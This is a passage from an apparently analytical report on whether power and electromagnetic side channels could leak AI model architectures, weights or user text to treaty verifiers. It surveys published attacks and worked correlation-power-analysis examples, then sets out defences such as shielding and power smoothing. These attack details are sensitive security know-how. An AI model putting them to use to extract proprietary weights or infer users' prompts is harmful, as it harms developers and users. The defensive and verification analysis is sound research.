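Accuracy fell further when the hardware or software was unfamiliar. The program's labeling accuracy averaged 70.5 percent when Xiao and colleagues trained it on data from one generation of GPU and tested it on another. Accuracy was 67 percent when they trained it on networks running in PyTorch and tested it on networks running in TensorFlow, a competing software library. Training on both libraries brought accuracy back to about 95 percent, so an attacker who can guess the likely software can prepare for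 it.

ModelSpy reconstructs new arrangements of familiar layers, but it performs poorly on layers whose type or dimensions did not appear in its training data, even when the difference is as small as a filter with an even width. This makes it less useful to an advanced rival, who would learn most from the parts of a design that aren't standard. The program might identify the standard parts correctly and mislabel the new one, although a human analyst could notice that a segment of the signal looked strange.

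Xiao and colleagues also retrained four of the reconstructed image networks from scratch, and each came within one percentage point of the original's accuracy. This is weaker evidence of an exact copy than it seems, because many slightly different networks perform about equally well on the same test. In a similar comparison by Maia and colleagues, the reconstructed AlexNet beat the original by more than three points. But a rival who only wants a working design would be satisfied with any of these reconstructions.

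ModelSpy's range suggests that a visiting treaty inspector might be able to record emissions with equipment in a backpack. However, the experiments used single GPUs in ordinary desktop computers. Xiao and colleagues did not test the method in a data center, where the inspector would receive overlapping signals from many chips of the same type, through metal racks.

### Energon

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used far slower measurements. They used an Nvidia tool to take seven readings per second of the power and temperature reported by an Nvidia A40, a data center GPU. Any user of the chip could request these figures without special privileges. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes earlier work that used the same tool to classify image networks.

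In the main test, Chaudhuri and colleagues used eight published language models from four families, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They made 100 recordings of each model, running it repeatedly for 120 seconds each time. They trained a program on 80 percent of the recordings and tested it on the rest. It identified the right family 89 percent of the time on average, and 95 percent in the best of five rounds. Separate programs distinguished four versions of Google's T5 by their number of attention heads, and two Meta models by their number of layers, with no errors.

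At seven readings per second, the meter shows how hard a model works the chip on average and how quickly the chip heats up, but it is too slow to distinguish individual layers. A two-minute recording contains 840 power readings, and averaging them removes most of the random variation. If single readings scatter by 10 watts and the errors are independent, the average is accurate to about a third of a watt, so two models whose power differs by 5 watts are easy to tell apart.

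Chaudhuri and colleagues had first tried taking 10 and 100 readings per second during a single run of a small model, but the recordings were very short and showed no pattern. They then wanted one reading per second, but the slowest rate they could set was seven. At that rate, a single run on a laptop GPU showed power rising in steps as the model translated a phrase word by word. Among the five small models they built, those with more layers produced more steps, but they did not use the steps to reconstruct a model they had not seen. Their main test, on the A40, used repeated runs rather than a single one.

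The short list of candidates accounts for much of the remaining accuracy. Half of the eight models belonged to the T5 family, so a program that always answered "T5" would have been right half the time. The four T5 versions range from 60 million to 3 billion parameters, which should make them easier to tell apart. Guessing between the two Meta models would succeed half the time. The same models appeared in training and testing, and every recording began with the GPU at 28°C.

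Energon therefore doesn't show that a slow meter can reveal an unknown architecture. Many combinations of depth, width, batch size and software could produce the same average power. Temperature adds little, because the heat comes from the power. But a rival who suspects that a data center is running one of a few known models might be able to confirm which, even with a meter limited to a few readings per second. The survey recommends restricting or slowing access to the GPU's power readings, and Energon suggests that they would have to be slowed to well below seven per second to stop this kind of identification.

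Running other programs on the same chip reduced accuracy less than the results of Maia and colleagues might suggest. Energon still identified the right model family 89 percent of the time on average while a second program multiplied matrices. Steady background work raises the average power by a roughly constant amount, which a trained program can correct for, but it can hide the dips in power that mark the ends of layers.

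Chaudhuri and colleagues informed Nvidia before publishing. The company replied that customers should turn off telemetry, the data a chip reports about itself, in security-sensitive settings. Its examples were Confidential Computing, which protects data from the machine's owner, and Multi-Instance GPU, which divides one chip among several users. Nvidia also said it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose.

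A treaty meter outside the chip would work the same with telemetry turned off. But an agreement that relied on the chips' own power figures would require operators to leave telemetry on, even though the manufacturer advises sensitive customers to disable it.

### How the tests compare with a frontier training run

| Experiment | Task | Hardware | Readings per second | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
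| Maia and colleagues | Reconstruction | Desktop GPUs | 47,000 | Mostly image networks, up to 101 layers |
| Gao and colleagues | Reconstruction | Workstation processor | 1,000 | Image networks, up to 152 layers |
| Horváth and colleagues | Choice from 15 | Small embedded GPU | 1 billion | Image networks, up to 43 million parameters |
| Xiao and colleagues | Reconstruction | Desktop GPUs | 10,000 after processing | Image networks, up to 152 layers, and small language models |
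| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Choice from 8 | Data center GPU | 7 | Language models, up to 3 billion parameters |

All five experiments recorded inference, with the whole model on one chip. Their best results also depended on practice recordings from the same type of chip and the same software. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has about 135 times as many parameters as the largest model in the table, and Meta used thousands of GPUs to train it.

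Training includes the same forward pass as inference, so the segments that identify layers should still occur. An attacker would have to separate them from the backward pass, which needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and from the optimizer update. Maia and colleagues did not try this, but they suggested that training might be easier to analyze because the same pattern repeats many times.

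Averaging repeated measurements reduces random noise in proportion to the square root of the number of repetitions. A training run that completes one iteration per second gives an attacker 86,400 repetitions a day, enough to reduce the noise almost 300-fold. The attacker would need to line up the iterations precisely, and small differences in timing would blur the short layers first. ModelSpy's recordings lasted about 0.12 seconds on average, whereas a treaty probe might stay in place for months. An operator would therefore be unwise to take comfort from the lack of published attacks on training.

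### Practices that blur the trace

Large developers run their models quite differently from the researchers in these experiments. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) lists several sources of noise in such recordings, including inputs of varying size, mixed number formats, hardware scheduling and optimizations by the compiler (the software that prepares a program for the chip).

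One common optimization fuses several steps into a single kernel, so that intermediate results don't have to travel to memory and back. This removes the dip between the steps. Xiao and colleagues handled simple cases by adding combined labels such as "convolution plus activation", and lost little accuracy. A developer that writes its own unusual kernels would be harder to attack, because outsiders would have no practice recordings of them. But fusing the steps inside a layer does not hide how many times the layer repeats, so a model's depth may remain visible even when the details of each layer are hidden.

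Large batches produce a strong signal, but in a commercial service the number of tokens in a batch changes as requests come and go. This changes how long each layer takes to run, so an attacker could mistake a busy moment for a wider model.

Generating text for a small number of users avoids this problem, because the chip then spends most of its time reading weights from memory. The time a layer takes depends mainly on the size of its weights in bytes, and much less on the batch size. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so a layer of 218 million 16-bit parameters would take about 0.13 milliseconds. In principle, a rival with a fast probe could estimate the parameter count from that time without knowing the batch size. This is only arithmetic, and long conversations would complicate it by adding other data to read.

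Frontier models don't fit on one chip, so developers split them across many, in more than one way. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the layers. If a developer spreads 126 layers over 16 groups, a sensor on one chip records signals from about eight layers, and a rival has to learn the number of groups from another source. In tensor parallelism, several chips each compute a slice of every layer. If eight chips share the layers, each does an eighth of the work, and a rival who mistook one chip's slice for the whole would get a hidden dimension almost three times too small. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the chips' signals, but leave this for future work. Measuring many chips with one meter creates different problems because the meter records the sum of their signals.

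Mixture-of-experts models also break the link between time and size, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Part of each layer consists of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts in each of its 24 layers and uses four at a time. The arithmetic for one token therefore involves only an eighth of the expert parameters, and a rival who estimated the model's size from that arithmetic alone would miss the other seven-eighths. A large batch usually uses all the experts, but the arithmetic per token stays the same.

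An operator could also deliberately obscure the trace. Maia and colleagues inserted extra steps whose results the network never used. Their program labeled these steps correctly but could not identify them as irrelevant, so it reconstructed the wrong architecture. The extra steps slow the model down, and under compute accounting the operator would have to declare them and probably explain them.

### What routing choices reveal about users

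Mixture-of-experts models create a separate privacy problem, because the router's choice of experts depends on the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested how much of the text they could recover from these choices. They ran 100 million tokens of web text through gpt-oss-20b and recorded which four experts each layer selected for each token. They then trained a second model to reconstruct the text from these choices.

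On new passages of 32 tokens, the program recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens exactly. A simpler program that considered each token separately recovered 63.1 percent, so the surrounding tokens helped a great deal. The result is less surprising given how much information the choices across all 24 layers may carry. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated up to 206 bits per token, though much of this is repetition between layers, and identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes less than 18 bits.

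Nuriyev and Kulp took perfect records of the router's choices from the software and made no physical measurements. When they randomized some of the choices to imitate measurement errors, the attack became less accurate but did not fail completely. They expect that an attacker could infer the choices from power or electromagnetic signals, especially if different experts sit on different chips.

*GATEBLEED* (2025) offers limited support for this. The attack exploits the way an Intel processor switches its AI circuits on and off to save power. In every trial, it identified which of two experts a small model had used. But one expert had 24 layers and the other 16 or fewer, and the signal weakened as the two became more alike. The experts within a layer of a large language model are usually the same size.

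A busy accelerator also processes many users' tokens together, so a sensor would show, at best, how much work each expert received, not which token went where. Those totals still reveal something about the input. *CipherGenome* (2026) describes a system that runs a mixture-of-experts model on encrypted genetic data. Using only the number of tokens sent to each expert, a simple program correctly identified which of 16 groups of organisms a sequence came from in 54.9 percent of cases, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing. By analogy, the totals from a language model might reveal what kind of text its users were sending, such as computer code or a particular language, but not the words.

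The text a model processes during training belongs to the developer. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) examines whether routing records could show that a particular example was in the private data used to fine-tune a model (train it further for a specific purpose). A treaty probe could contribute to such an attack only if it first recovered the routing.

Operators can hide the totals by padding the less busy experts with dummy tokens. In *CipherGenome*, padding every expert in a layer to match the busiest one cut the program's accuracy to 8.9 percent and required processing 38 percent more tokens. Stronger padding removed the leak entirely but required 2.71 times the original processing.

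## Recovering a model's weights from power and electromagnetic signals

An accelerator goes through the same steps whether it multiplies by 0.2 or by 0.7, so a recording can reveal a model's architecture but almost nothing about its weights. To recover weights, an attacker has to detect the much smaller differences in power caused by the numbers themselves. Mohammadi and colleagues also contrast encryption keys, which are short and have a fixed length, with networks that may have billions of weights to recover.

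### Correlation power analysis

The main method comes from attacks on encryption. A chip keeps the number it is working on in a register, a small store beside the arithmetic units, as a row of bits. When a new number replaces the old one, each bit that changes uses a little energy. To compute a layer's output, the chip multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w* and adds the product to a running total *z*. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, model the signal from each step as the number of bits that flip in the total:

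$$z_{i+1} = z_i + w_i x_i, \qquad L_i = \mathrm{HW}(z_i \oplus z_{i+1}).$$

The symbol ⊕ marks the bits that differ between the two totals, and HW (for Hamming weight) counts them.

An attacker who knows the inputs guesses a weight, predicts the number of flips for each input, and checks the predictions against the measured power. Suppose the total is 5, or 0101 in binary, and the weight is 1, 2 or 3. The predicted flips are:

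| Guessed weight | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For example, with a guess of 2 and an input of 2, the total becomes 9, or 1001 in binary, so two bits flip. If the measured power for the three inputs is 10.1, 10.9 and 12.0 units, its correlation with the predictions is 0.996 for a weight of 2 and 0.58 for a weight of 1. A weight of 3 would flip the same number of bits for every input, which doesn't match the varying power, so the weight is probably 2.

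A real attack may involve tens of thousands of candidates for each weight, and other activity on the chip adds noise. The attacker therefore records many traces, each a measurement of power or emissions during one run of the model, and picks the candidate whose predicted signal correlates best with them. The attacker then uses that weight to calculate the next total, which is needed to recover the next weight.

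Recovering weights this way only works if the attacker knows the architecture, the inputs and roughly when each multiplication happens. The weights also have to stay the same from trace to trace. During training they change with every iteration, about once a second, so the attacker can collect a long series of traces from one set of weights only after training, when the model is in use.

### From one multiplication at a time to a GPU

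The method can work very well on a simple chip. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) attacked a tiny network on a microcontroller with a related technique in which the attacker first practices on a device with known weights. After 50,000 practice traces, they needed 171 traces to recover one 32-bit weight exactly with 99 percent reliability. But they chose the input and targeted the first weight of the first layer, which the chip multiplied separately, before doing anything else.

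Doing several multiplications at once makes the attack much harder. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, built a circuit with an adjustable number of multipliers and measured the power of the whole chip. With one multiplier, they recovered two 8-bit weights from about 20,000 traces. With eight or more, they could not recover any weight from 100,000 traces. Even in a simulation without noise, the attack failed beyond about 15 multipliers. All the multipliers receive the same input at the same moment, so their power rises and falls together, and a wrong guess can fit better than the right one.

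Brosch and colleagues also had to slow the chip to a million clock cycles per second, because at higher speeds capacitors on the supply line blur the power of one cycle into the next. An H100 runs at about 1.8 billion cycles per second and, at its peak rate, performs some 270,000 multiply-and-add steps per cycle. Its design differs from the test circuit, so the limit of eight does not carry over exactly, but 270,000 is far above it.

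Attackers can get around this by holding a small electromagnetic probe over one part of the chip. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) used this method to extract weights from two small Nvidia GPUs made for robots and cameras. On one of them, the team recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image network. Some took up to 20 million traces, which the team spent ten days collecting, and the analysis then took about six minutes per weight. For a data center GPU, the paper suggests scanning each processing block or covering the blocks with several probes. An H100 has 132 such blocks, all under the cooling equipment it needs to run.

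### Kraken

For *Kraken*, four of the same researchers and a new colleague attacked tensor cores, the specialized units that do most of the matrix arithmetic in large models. They placed a probe right above the bare chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, one of the two GPUs in the earlier work, and took 20 billion readings per second while the chip ran a two-layer image network.

The tensor core multiplied each weight by 16 inputs at once. The researchers partly exploited this parallelism by predicting the combined bit flips of all 16 results instead of treating 15 of them as noise. Recovering a weight typically took 100,000 to 300,000 traces. The network also reused each weight at other moments, and in one example, combining three of these moments reduced the number of traces needed to about 10,000.

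The team recovered all 288 weights of the first layer but did not attack the second. They set three out of every four inputs to zero so that each result depended on a single weight. An attacker can't set a language model's inputs to zero this way, because the model first converts every token into a fixed list of numbers.

A separate experiment tested whether weights leak over a distance. From 100 centimeters away, through a pane of glass, an antenna recorded a desktop GPU, the Nvidia RTX 4090, running a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The number of tokens the model generated was clearly visible in the recordings. To look for weights, the researchers took three matrices in the first layer, assumed they already knew the first seven weights in a column of each, and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After 2 million traces, the true value ranked first for one matrix, fifth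 for another and twelfth for the third.

So the emissions carry some information about the weights at that distance, but the experiment identified only one weight exactly, and only when the neighboring weights were already known. The researchers don't consider the long-range attack practical yet, and they expect metal shielding to stop it.

They also point to an easier target than a whole model: the small set of extra weights that many companies train to adapt an open model. This method, called LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged, so an attacker who has the open model needs to recover only the extra weights, often millions instead of billions.

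### Why a network is harder to extract than a key

Published attacks have usually stopped after a layer or two, and many targeted networks with random weights. Qaiss and colleagues examined what it would take to extract whole, trained networks. They simulated an attacker who could read the exact number of flipped bits at every step. The networks classified small photographs into ten categories.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces needed |
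|---|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher | One step attacked | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

The traces reveal the exact AES key, but for the networks they give only a copy that is about as accurate as the original. Even 150,000 traces did not recover every weight of the smallest network exactly. The attack on ResNet-18 failed in the next-to-last layer, after computation that would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

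VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so the difference in how many traces they need comes mainly from depth. Qaiss and colleagues describe the growth in traces with depth as exponential. In VGG-11, the second layer took 500 traces and the fifth took 5,000, but 20,000 were enough for a working copy of all 11 layers, fewer than the increase between the second and fifth layers would suggest. Three networks are too few to predict how many traces a 100-layer model would need.

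Rounding is one reason for the difficulty. The simulated networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are spaced further apart the larger they get. Between 8 and 16, the gap is about 0.008. Suppose the running total is 8, the input is 1, and the attacker is choosing between a weight of 0.5 and the next possible value, about 0.5005. Both give a stored total of 8.5. The same bits flip, so the attacker can't use that trace to tell the two candidates apart. This happens more often later in a long sum, because the total tends to grow. For the last weights, neighboring candidates gave the same total for nearly every input. Attackers don't have this problem with ciphers, which scramble data so thoroughly that a small error in a guessed key usually changes the prediction.

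The other reason is that data becomes less varied in deeper layers. A classifier gradually discards whatever doesn't help it choose among its ten categories, and correlation analysis needs varied inputs to tell candidates apart. If an input to a weight is always zero, no number of traces will reveal that weight. Using real photographs instead of random inputs helped, as did choosing the part of each image where the inputs varied most.

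This second problem may be less severe in language models, which must choose among 100,000 or more tokens and so may keep more variety in their deep layers. Qaiss and colleagues did not test any language models. They also suggest that models using integers might be easier to attack, since adding integers involves no such rounding.

### Approximate copies and realistic noise

An attacker rarely needs an exact copy of a model. The 5,000-trace copy of the small network matched the original's accuracy of about 84 percent, even though many of its weights were slightly wrong. Rounding hides small errors from the attacker, but it also tends to stop them from affecting the result. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80 percent of the running totals matched the original again within a few additions. Many networks also replace negative numbers with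 zero between layers, which removes any error in those numbers.

A partial copy also has some value, because the attacker can keep the layers that were recovered accurately and train the rest, which takes less data than training the whole model from scratch.

Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise in the *BarraCUDA* recordings by adjusting their simulation until it gave similar results. Their estimate was a standard deviation of 850 flipped bits, while a 16-bit register can flip at most 16. At that noise level, 12.24 million traces were enough to recover exactly only 34 percent of the first-layer weights of a trained image network, and under 2 percent of those in the second layer.

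Better statistics can only help so much. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations*, use a limit on the information that any attack can extract from *q* readings with random noise:

$$I \le \frac{q}{2}\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR}).$$

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the signal's variance divided by the noise's. If the flips in a 16-bit register are random, their variance is 4, and the noise variance is 850², or 722,500. At that ratio, each reading carries at most four millionths of a bit. Picking one weight from about 35,000 candidates takes 15 bits, so an attack that uses one reading per trace needs almost 4 million traces, whatever the method of analysis. The attacker can reduce that number by getting a cleaner signal or by using more readings from each trace, as *Kraken* did.

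### How much a treaty meter could record

A similar calculation gives an upper limit on how much a treaty meter could reveal about a model's weights. Suppose a facility meter takes 10 readings per second and stores each as a 16-bit number. In a year it records about 5 billion bits. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits, so the meter would have to run for more than 3,000 years, even if every bit it recorded gave information about the weights. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), which would raise the figure to almost 9,000 years. Even a rough copy of a trillion-weight model, with 4 bits per weight, would take about 800 years.

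The true yield would be far lower. If the signal were as strong as the noise, Cheng's formula would allow half a bit per reading, or 20 megabytes a year. Almost all of that would describe changes in workload, batch size and cooling. Each reading also averages over a tenth of a second, in which one H100 at 50 percent utilization performs about 25 trillion multiply-and-add steps, and a facility meter adds up the power used by thousands of chips. The rival would also need to know the inputs, which include other customers' prompts when the model is in use.

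Ten million LoRA weights come to 160 million bits, and the slow meter records 5 billion bits in a year, so the bit count alone does not rule out recovering a target this small. The meter's averaging protects the weights because it leaves no usable trace of any single multiplication.

The count is even less reassuring for fast instruments. A probe on an accelerator's supply cable, taking 10 million 16-bit readings per second, would record 16 trillion bits in 28 hours. But each reading would still span about 180 clock cycles and up to 49 million multiply-and-add steps, whereas Brosch and colleagues lost the signal at eight multipliers. A rival using known methods would therefore have little chance of extracting weights from the cable. This conclusion is weaker than the one for the slow meter because it depends on current methods, while the slow meter could not record a whole frontier model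 under any method of analysis.

The attacks that have recovered weights from GPUs used a probe held against the chip. An agreement could rule this out by keeping all sensors outside the server's case, where a probe can still measure electrical current. If inspectors bring antennas, the operator has good reason to ask for a minimum distance or metal shielding, since the leakage that *Kraken* reports at one meter may become easier to exploit.

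## What remains of the signal when thousands of accelerators are measured together

Adding up the power draw of thousands of accelerators, and passing it through the equipment between them and the meter, removes most of the detail that single-chip attacks depend on. But the repeating pattern of a large training run's iterations is clearer in the total than on one chip. How well aggregation protects an operator depends on where the meter is and how closely the chips are synchronized.

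### Adding signals in step and out of step

Suppose the power of each chip contains a wave of size *a*. If the waves of *N* chips all peak together, the total contains a wave of size *Na*. If the timing of each is random, they partly cancel. With φ as a chip's position in its cycle, the average squared size of the total is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left|\sum_{j=1}^{N} a\,e^{i\phi_j}\right|^2\right] = N a^2,$$

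because the terms that involve two different chips average to zero. The typical size is therefore only √*N* times *a*.

For example, suppose each of 10,000 chips has power that varies by 100 watts in time with a training run and by another 100 watts independently of the other chips. At the building's meter, the shared variation adds up to 1 megawatt and the independent variations add up to about 10 kilowatts.

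In one measured training run, the power draw of real accelerators rose and fell almost in step. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, logged the power of 16 H100s in four servers while they fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters. Parshall analyzed these logs and found that the group's total power alternated between about 11 and 8.6 kilowatts roughly every ten seconds. The combined swing was 96 to 97 percent of the sum of the individual swings. If the chips' timing had been random, it would have been nearer 25 percent. Each reading was an average over the previous second, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the chips were synchronized to the millisecond.

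The same rule helps a verifier tell the rhythm of training from other rhythms. Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100's power-management system produces its own wave at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varies. They expect this wave to grow only as √*N*, because each card has its own controller. The combined signal from independent groups of inference servers should grow in a similar way.

But √*N* applies only if the signals are unrelated. If the power variations of 10,000 chips have a correlation of just 0.01, the variation in their total power is about ten times as large as the rule predicts. The chips in a training run have a lot in common, since they run the same kinds of layers in much the same order. Adding up their power removes whatever differs from chip to chip, such as the noise of individual voltage regulators, but it doesn't remove the architecture's signal unless the chips'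 timing differs or something smooths their power.

### A single A100 and a synchronized cluster

On a single A100 training a small model, the cadence changed the card's power by only about 0.4 percent. For a synchronized cluster, Kimpson and colleagues model a drop of roughly 30 percent in each iteration.

Adding chips together can't explain that difference. Ten thousand copies of the A100's signal, perfectly in step, would multiply both the swing and the total power by 10,000, so the swing would still be 0.4 percent of the total. A single card has no other cards to exchange gradients with, so it never pauses to communicate as a cluster does.

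The 30 percent figure comes from a model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), based on published descriptions of data center and GPU power. Ko and Zhu could not test the model against a whole facility because such records are proprietary. The swing in the 16-GPU logs was 21 to 22 percent of GPU power, but Parshall estimates that it would be only about 9 percent at a building's meter, since cooling, fans and ordinary processors don't follow the training cycle. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating, a drop of 80 percent. The true swing for a given run could plausibly be a third of the modeled one or three times as large.

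### How timing differences blur the detail

The exchange of gradients resynchronizes all the chips once per iteration, so small delays can't build up over hours. Within an iteration, though, some chips run slightly ahead of others, a difference called skew.

If a chip is late by δ seconds, its wave at frequency *f* shifts by 2π*f*δ. A delay of one millisecond hardly matters to a wave that lasts a second, but it moves a 1,000 Hz wave by a full cycle. If the delays follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation *s*, the in-step part of the total shrinks by the factor

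$$e^{-(2\pi f s)^2/2}.$$

The largest Llama 3 model illustrates how combined measurement affects the signs of a model's architecture. In this example, eight H100s share each layer and a batch contains 8,192 tokens. By the rule of thumb used for single chips, each layer takes about 14 milliseconds in the forward pass, so the layers repeat about 70 times per second. The table shows how much of several periodic signals would remain.

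| Rhythm | Skew of 0.1 ms | Skew of 1 ms | Skew of 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cadence, 1 Hz | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Layers in the example, 70 Hz | 99.9% | 91% | 0.006% |
| 100 Hz | 99.8% | 82% | Practically none |
| Short steps within a layer, 1,000 Hz | 82% | Practically none | None |

The skews in the table are assumptions, and the only published measurement relevant to them comes from Meta. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt data center with 83,000 GB200s, a newer Nvidia GPU. It reports "millisecond divergence" between the power peaks of different GPUs and racks, even during synchronous training, but gives no distribution. One millisecond is therefore about the right order of magnitude, but a difference of a few milliseconds would matter a great deal at 70 Hz. A skew of 3 milliseconds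 would leave 42 percent of the layer rhythm, and 5 milliseconds would leave 9 percent.

Skew of about a millisecond would therefore hide the short steps inside a layer but not the repetition of the layers, which a rival would count to find a model's depth. Pipeline parallelism makes the layers even harder to count. If 16 groups of chips hold different layers, the groups probably start their layers at different moments, so their combined repeating signal is only about 4 times as large as one group's, instead of 16 times.

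The formula also leaves out a random remainder, which for 10,000 chips is about 1 percent of the signal they would produce if perfectly synchronized. If the delays change between iterations, a rival who averages many iterations will average out the remainder too. If each chip's delay stays the same, the remainder repeats and averaging makes it clearer, but the unknown delays still scramble its shape.

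### What the electrical equipment filters out

Between the chip and the grid, the power passes through several stages that store a little energy and so smooth out rapid changes. The table is based mainly on descriptions by Jensen and colleagues, with the rack power supply from Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*

| Equipment | What it smooths | Effect on a one-second training cycle |
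|---|---|---|
| Regulators near the chip | Changes shorter than about 1 millisecond | Almost none |
| Rack power supply | Changes shorter than about 50 milliseconds | Small |
| Extra capacitors in Nvidia's GB300 racks | Changes of up to 60 milliseconds | Small |
| Uninterruptible power supply (UPS) | Power cuts, but not repeated swings lasting seconds | Small |
| Batteries at each rack | Swings lasting seconds | Large |
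| A battery for the whole site | Swings lasting seconds | Large at the grid connection, none inside the building |

The rack power supply probably hides the most about architecture. A GPU can change its power within microseconds, but Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the supply holds its input current for one or two cycles of the grid's alternating current. On a 60 Hz grid, the current can therefore adjust only 30 to 60 times per second. By the same Nyquist rule that applies to meters, it can accurately follow rhythms only up to 15 to 30 Hz. The layers at 70 Hz are too fast, and so are those of the backward pass, which take twice as long and repeat at about 35 Hz. Larger layers or bigger batches would slow these rhythms and might bring them closer to the limit.

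Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) write in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that power supplies normally hide the 50-millisecond bursts in which GPUs exceed their rated power, but that some designs may let them through. An operator who wants to rely on a power supply to hide these bursts could test it by recording power at high speed on both sides and comparing the recordings.

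Some equipment also adds its own oscillations. At a Meta facility, interaction between the power supplies and the building's wiring produced waves at 49 and 71 Hz. A rival might easily mistake the 71 Hz wave for the layers in the example above. The utility Dominion Energy traced another oscillation, at 14.7 to 14.8 Hz, to the input stage of a Virginia data center's UPS units. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe an episode of about two hours, while Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, say the oscillation persisted over several months.

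### Power smoothing

None of the standard equipment removes a cycle as slow as one second, so data center operators have begun to smooth it deliberately. Large swings can damage generators and other equipment on the grid, and some utilities now limit them. Southern Company, for example, allows a facility's power to vary by at most 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, and by 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55 Hz. It applies the limit in steps of 0.1 Hz.

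These limits allow far more variation than an operator could permit if it wanted to hide the signal. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that each H100 adds a swing of 667 watts at the grid, or 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs in step. The main wave in that square-shaped swing is 24.9 megawatts, and the operator would have to cut it by about 60 percent to meet Southern Company's limit. That would leave 10 megawatts at a site that draws perhaps 160 megawatts in total, and a meter would easily record the cadence.

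Meta went much further with software. Ardestani and colleagues describe a small program that runs pointless calculations on each GPU, drawing up to about 800 watts, and backs off when it detects that it is slowing the real work. On a training cluster spanning a whole site, this removed the visible pulses and slowed training by less than 3 percent. A similar program in the study by Choukse and colleagues slowed the work by less than 5 percent. Both waste energy, and the pointless calculations would add to the operations a verifier has to account for. A fast probe near the chip can still distinguish real work from filler, even if the power looks flat at one reading per second.

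Hardware can help smooth power swings. Nvidia's GB200 chips have limits on how fast their power can change, a minimum power level, and a delay before they wind down. The cloud company Oracle chose to smooth power with software on its existing machines. According to Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*, the smoothing built into some newer Nvidia racks lasts only one or two years, depending on use.

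Jensen and colleagues built a rack-sized prototype that uses a battery instead. The battery charges when the servers' power falls and discharges when it rises, so the upstream supply sees a gradual change over tens of seconds. Their control rule implies that a wave of frequency *f* shrinks to

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\beta^2 + (2\pi f)^2}}$$

of its original size, where β sets how quickly the upstream power may change. With β at 0.1 per second, a 10-megawatt wave at 0.9 Hz would shrink to about 180 kilowatts. Its frequency would still be 0.9 Hz.

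Whether a meter could detect the remaining signal depends on the other loads. Parshall added the logged 16-GPU job to real recordings from the Caltech campus, with its power split evenly over the supply's three wires. On a line carrying about 5.5 megavolt-amperes, the job's swing had to be 9 to 11 times larger, about 25 kilowatts or roughly half a percent of the load, before a detector found it in 80 percent of hours. The 180 kilowatts left by the battery would also be about half a percent of the load at a 35-megawatt site, so it would be barely detectable against a similar background. A data center with fewer unrelated machines might be quieter than a campus.

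An operator running several jobs can also reduce the swing in total power by delaying some of them. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes choosing start times a few seconds apart so that one job's peaks coincide with another's dips. This reduces the swing without a battery, but each job keeps its own cadence.

A battery or other smoothing equipment hides power swings only from meters on its grid side. If the battery is at the grid connection, the power flowing through the building's wiring is still unsmoothed. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a verifier could put a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training run. If the batteries are inside the racks, the meter has to move closer to the chips, where it could pick up more than the run's cadence.

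### Recordings from real facilities

The best evidence that a workload's rhythm can pass through all this equipment comes from outside the data centers. Dominion recorded its grid with fast instruments for a year, and the recordings contained an oscillation at about 0.40 Hz. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, it first looked like a grid stability problem but turned out to be a data center workload cycling between high and low power. If a utility can detect this from the grid, a treaty meter on the building's input should detect it easily.

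Measurements taken closer to the chips are consistent with this. Choukse and colleagues, who include staff from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, recorded the power drawn by a large training job on racks of H100s. Most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, and they report cycles lasting from less than a second to tens of seconds.

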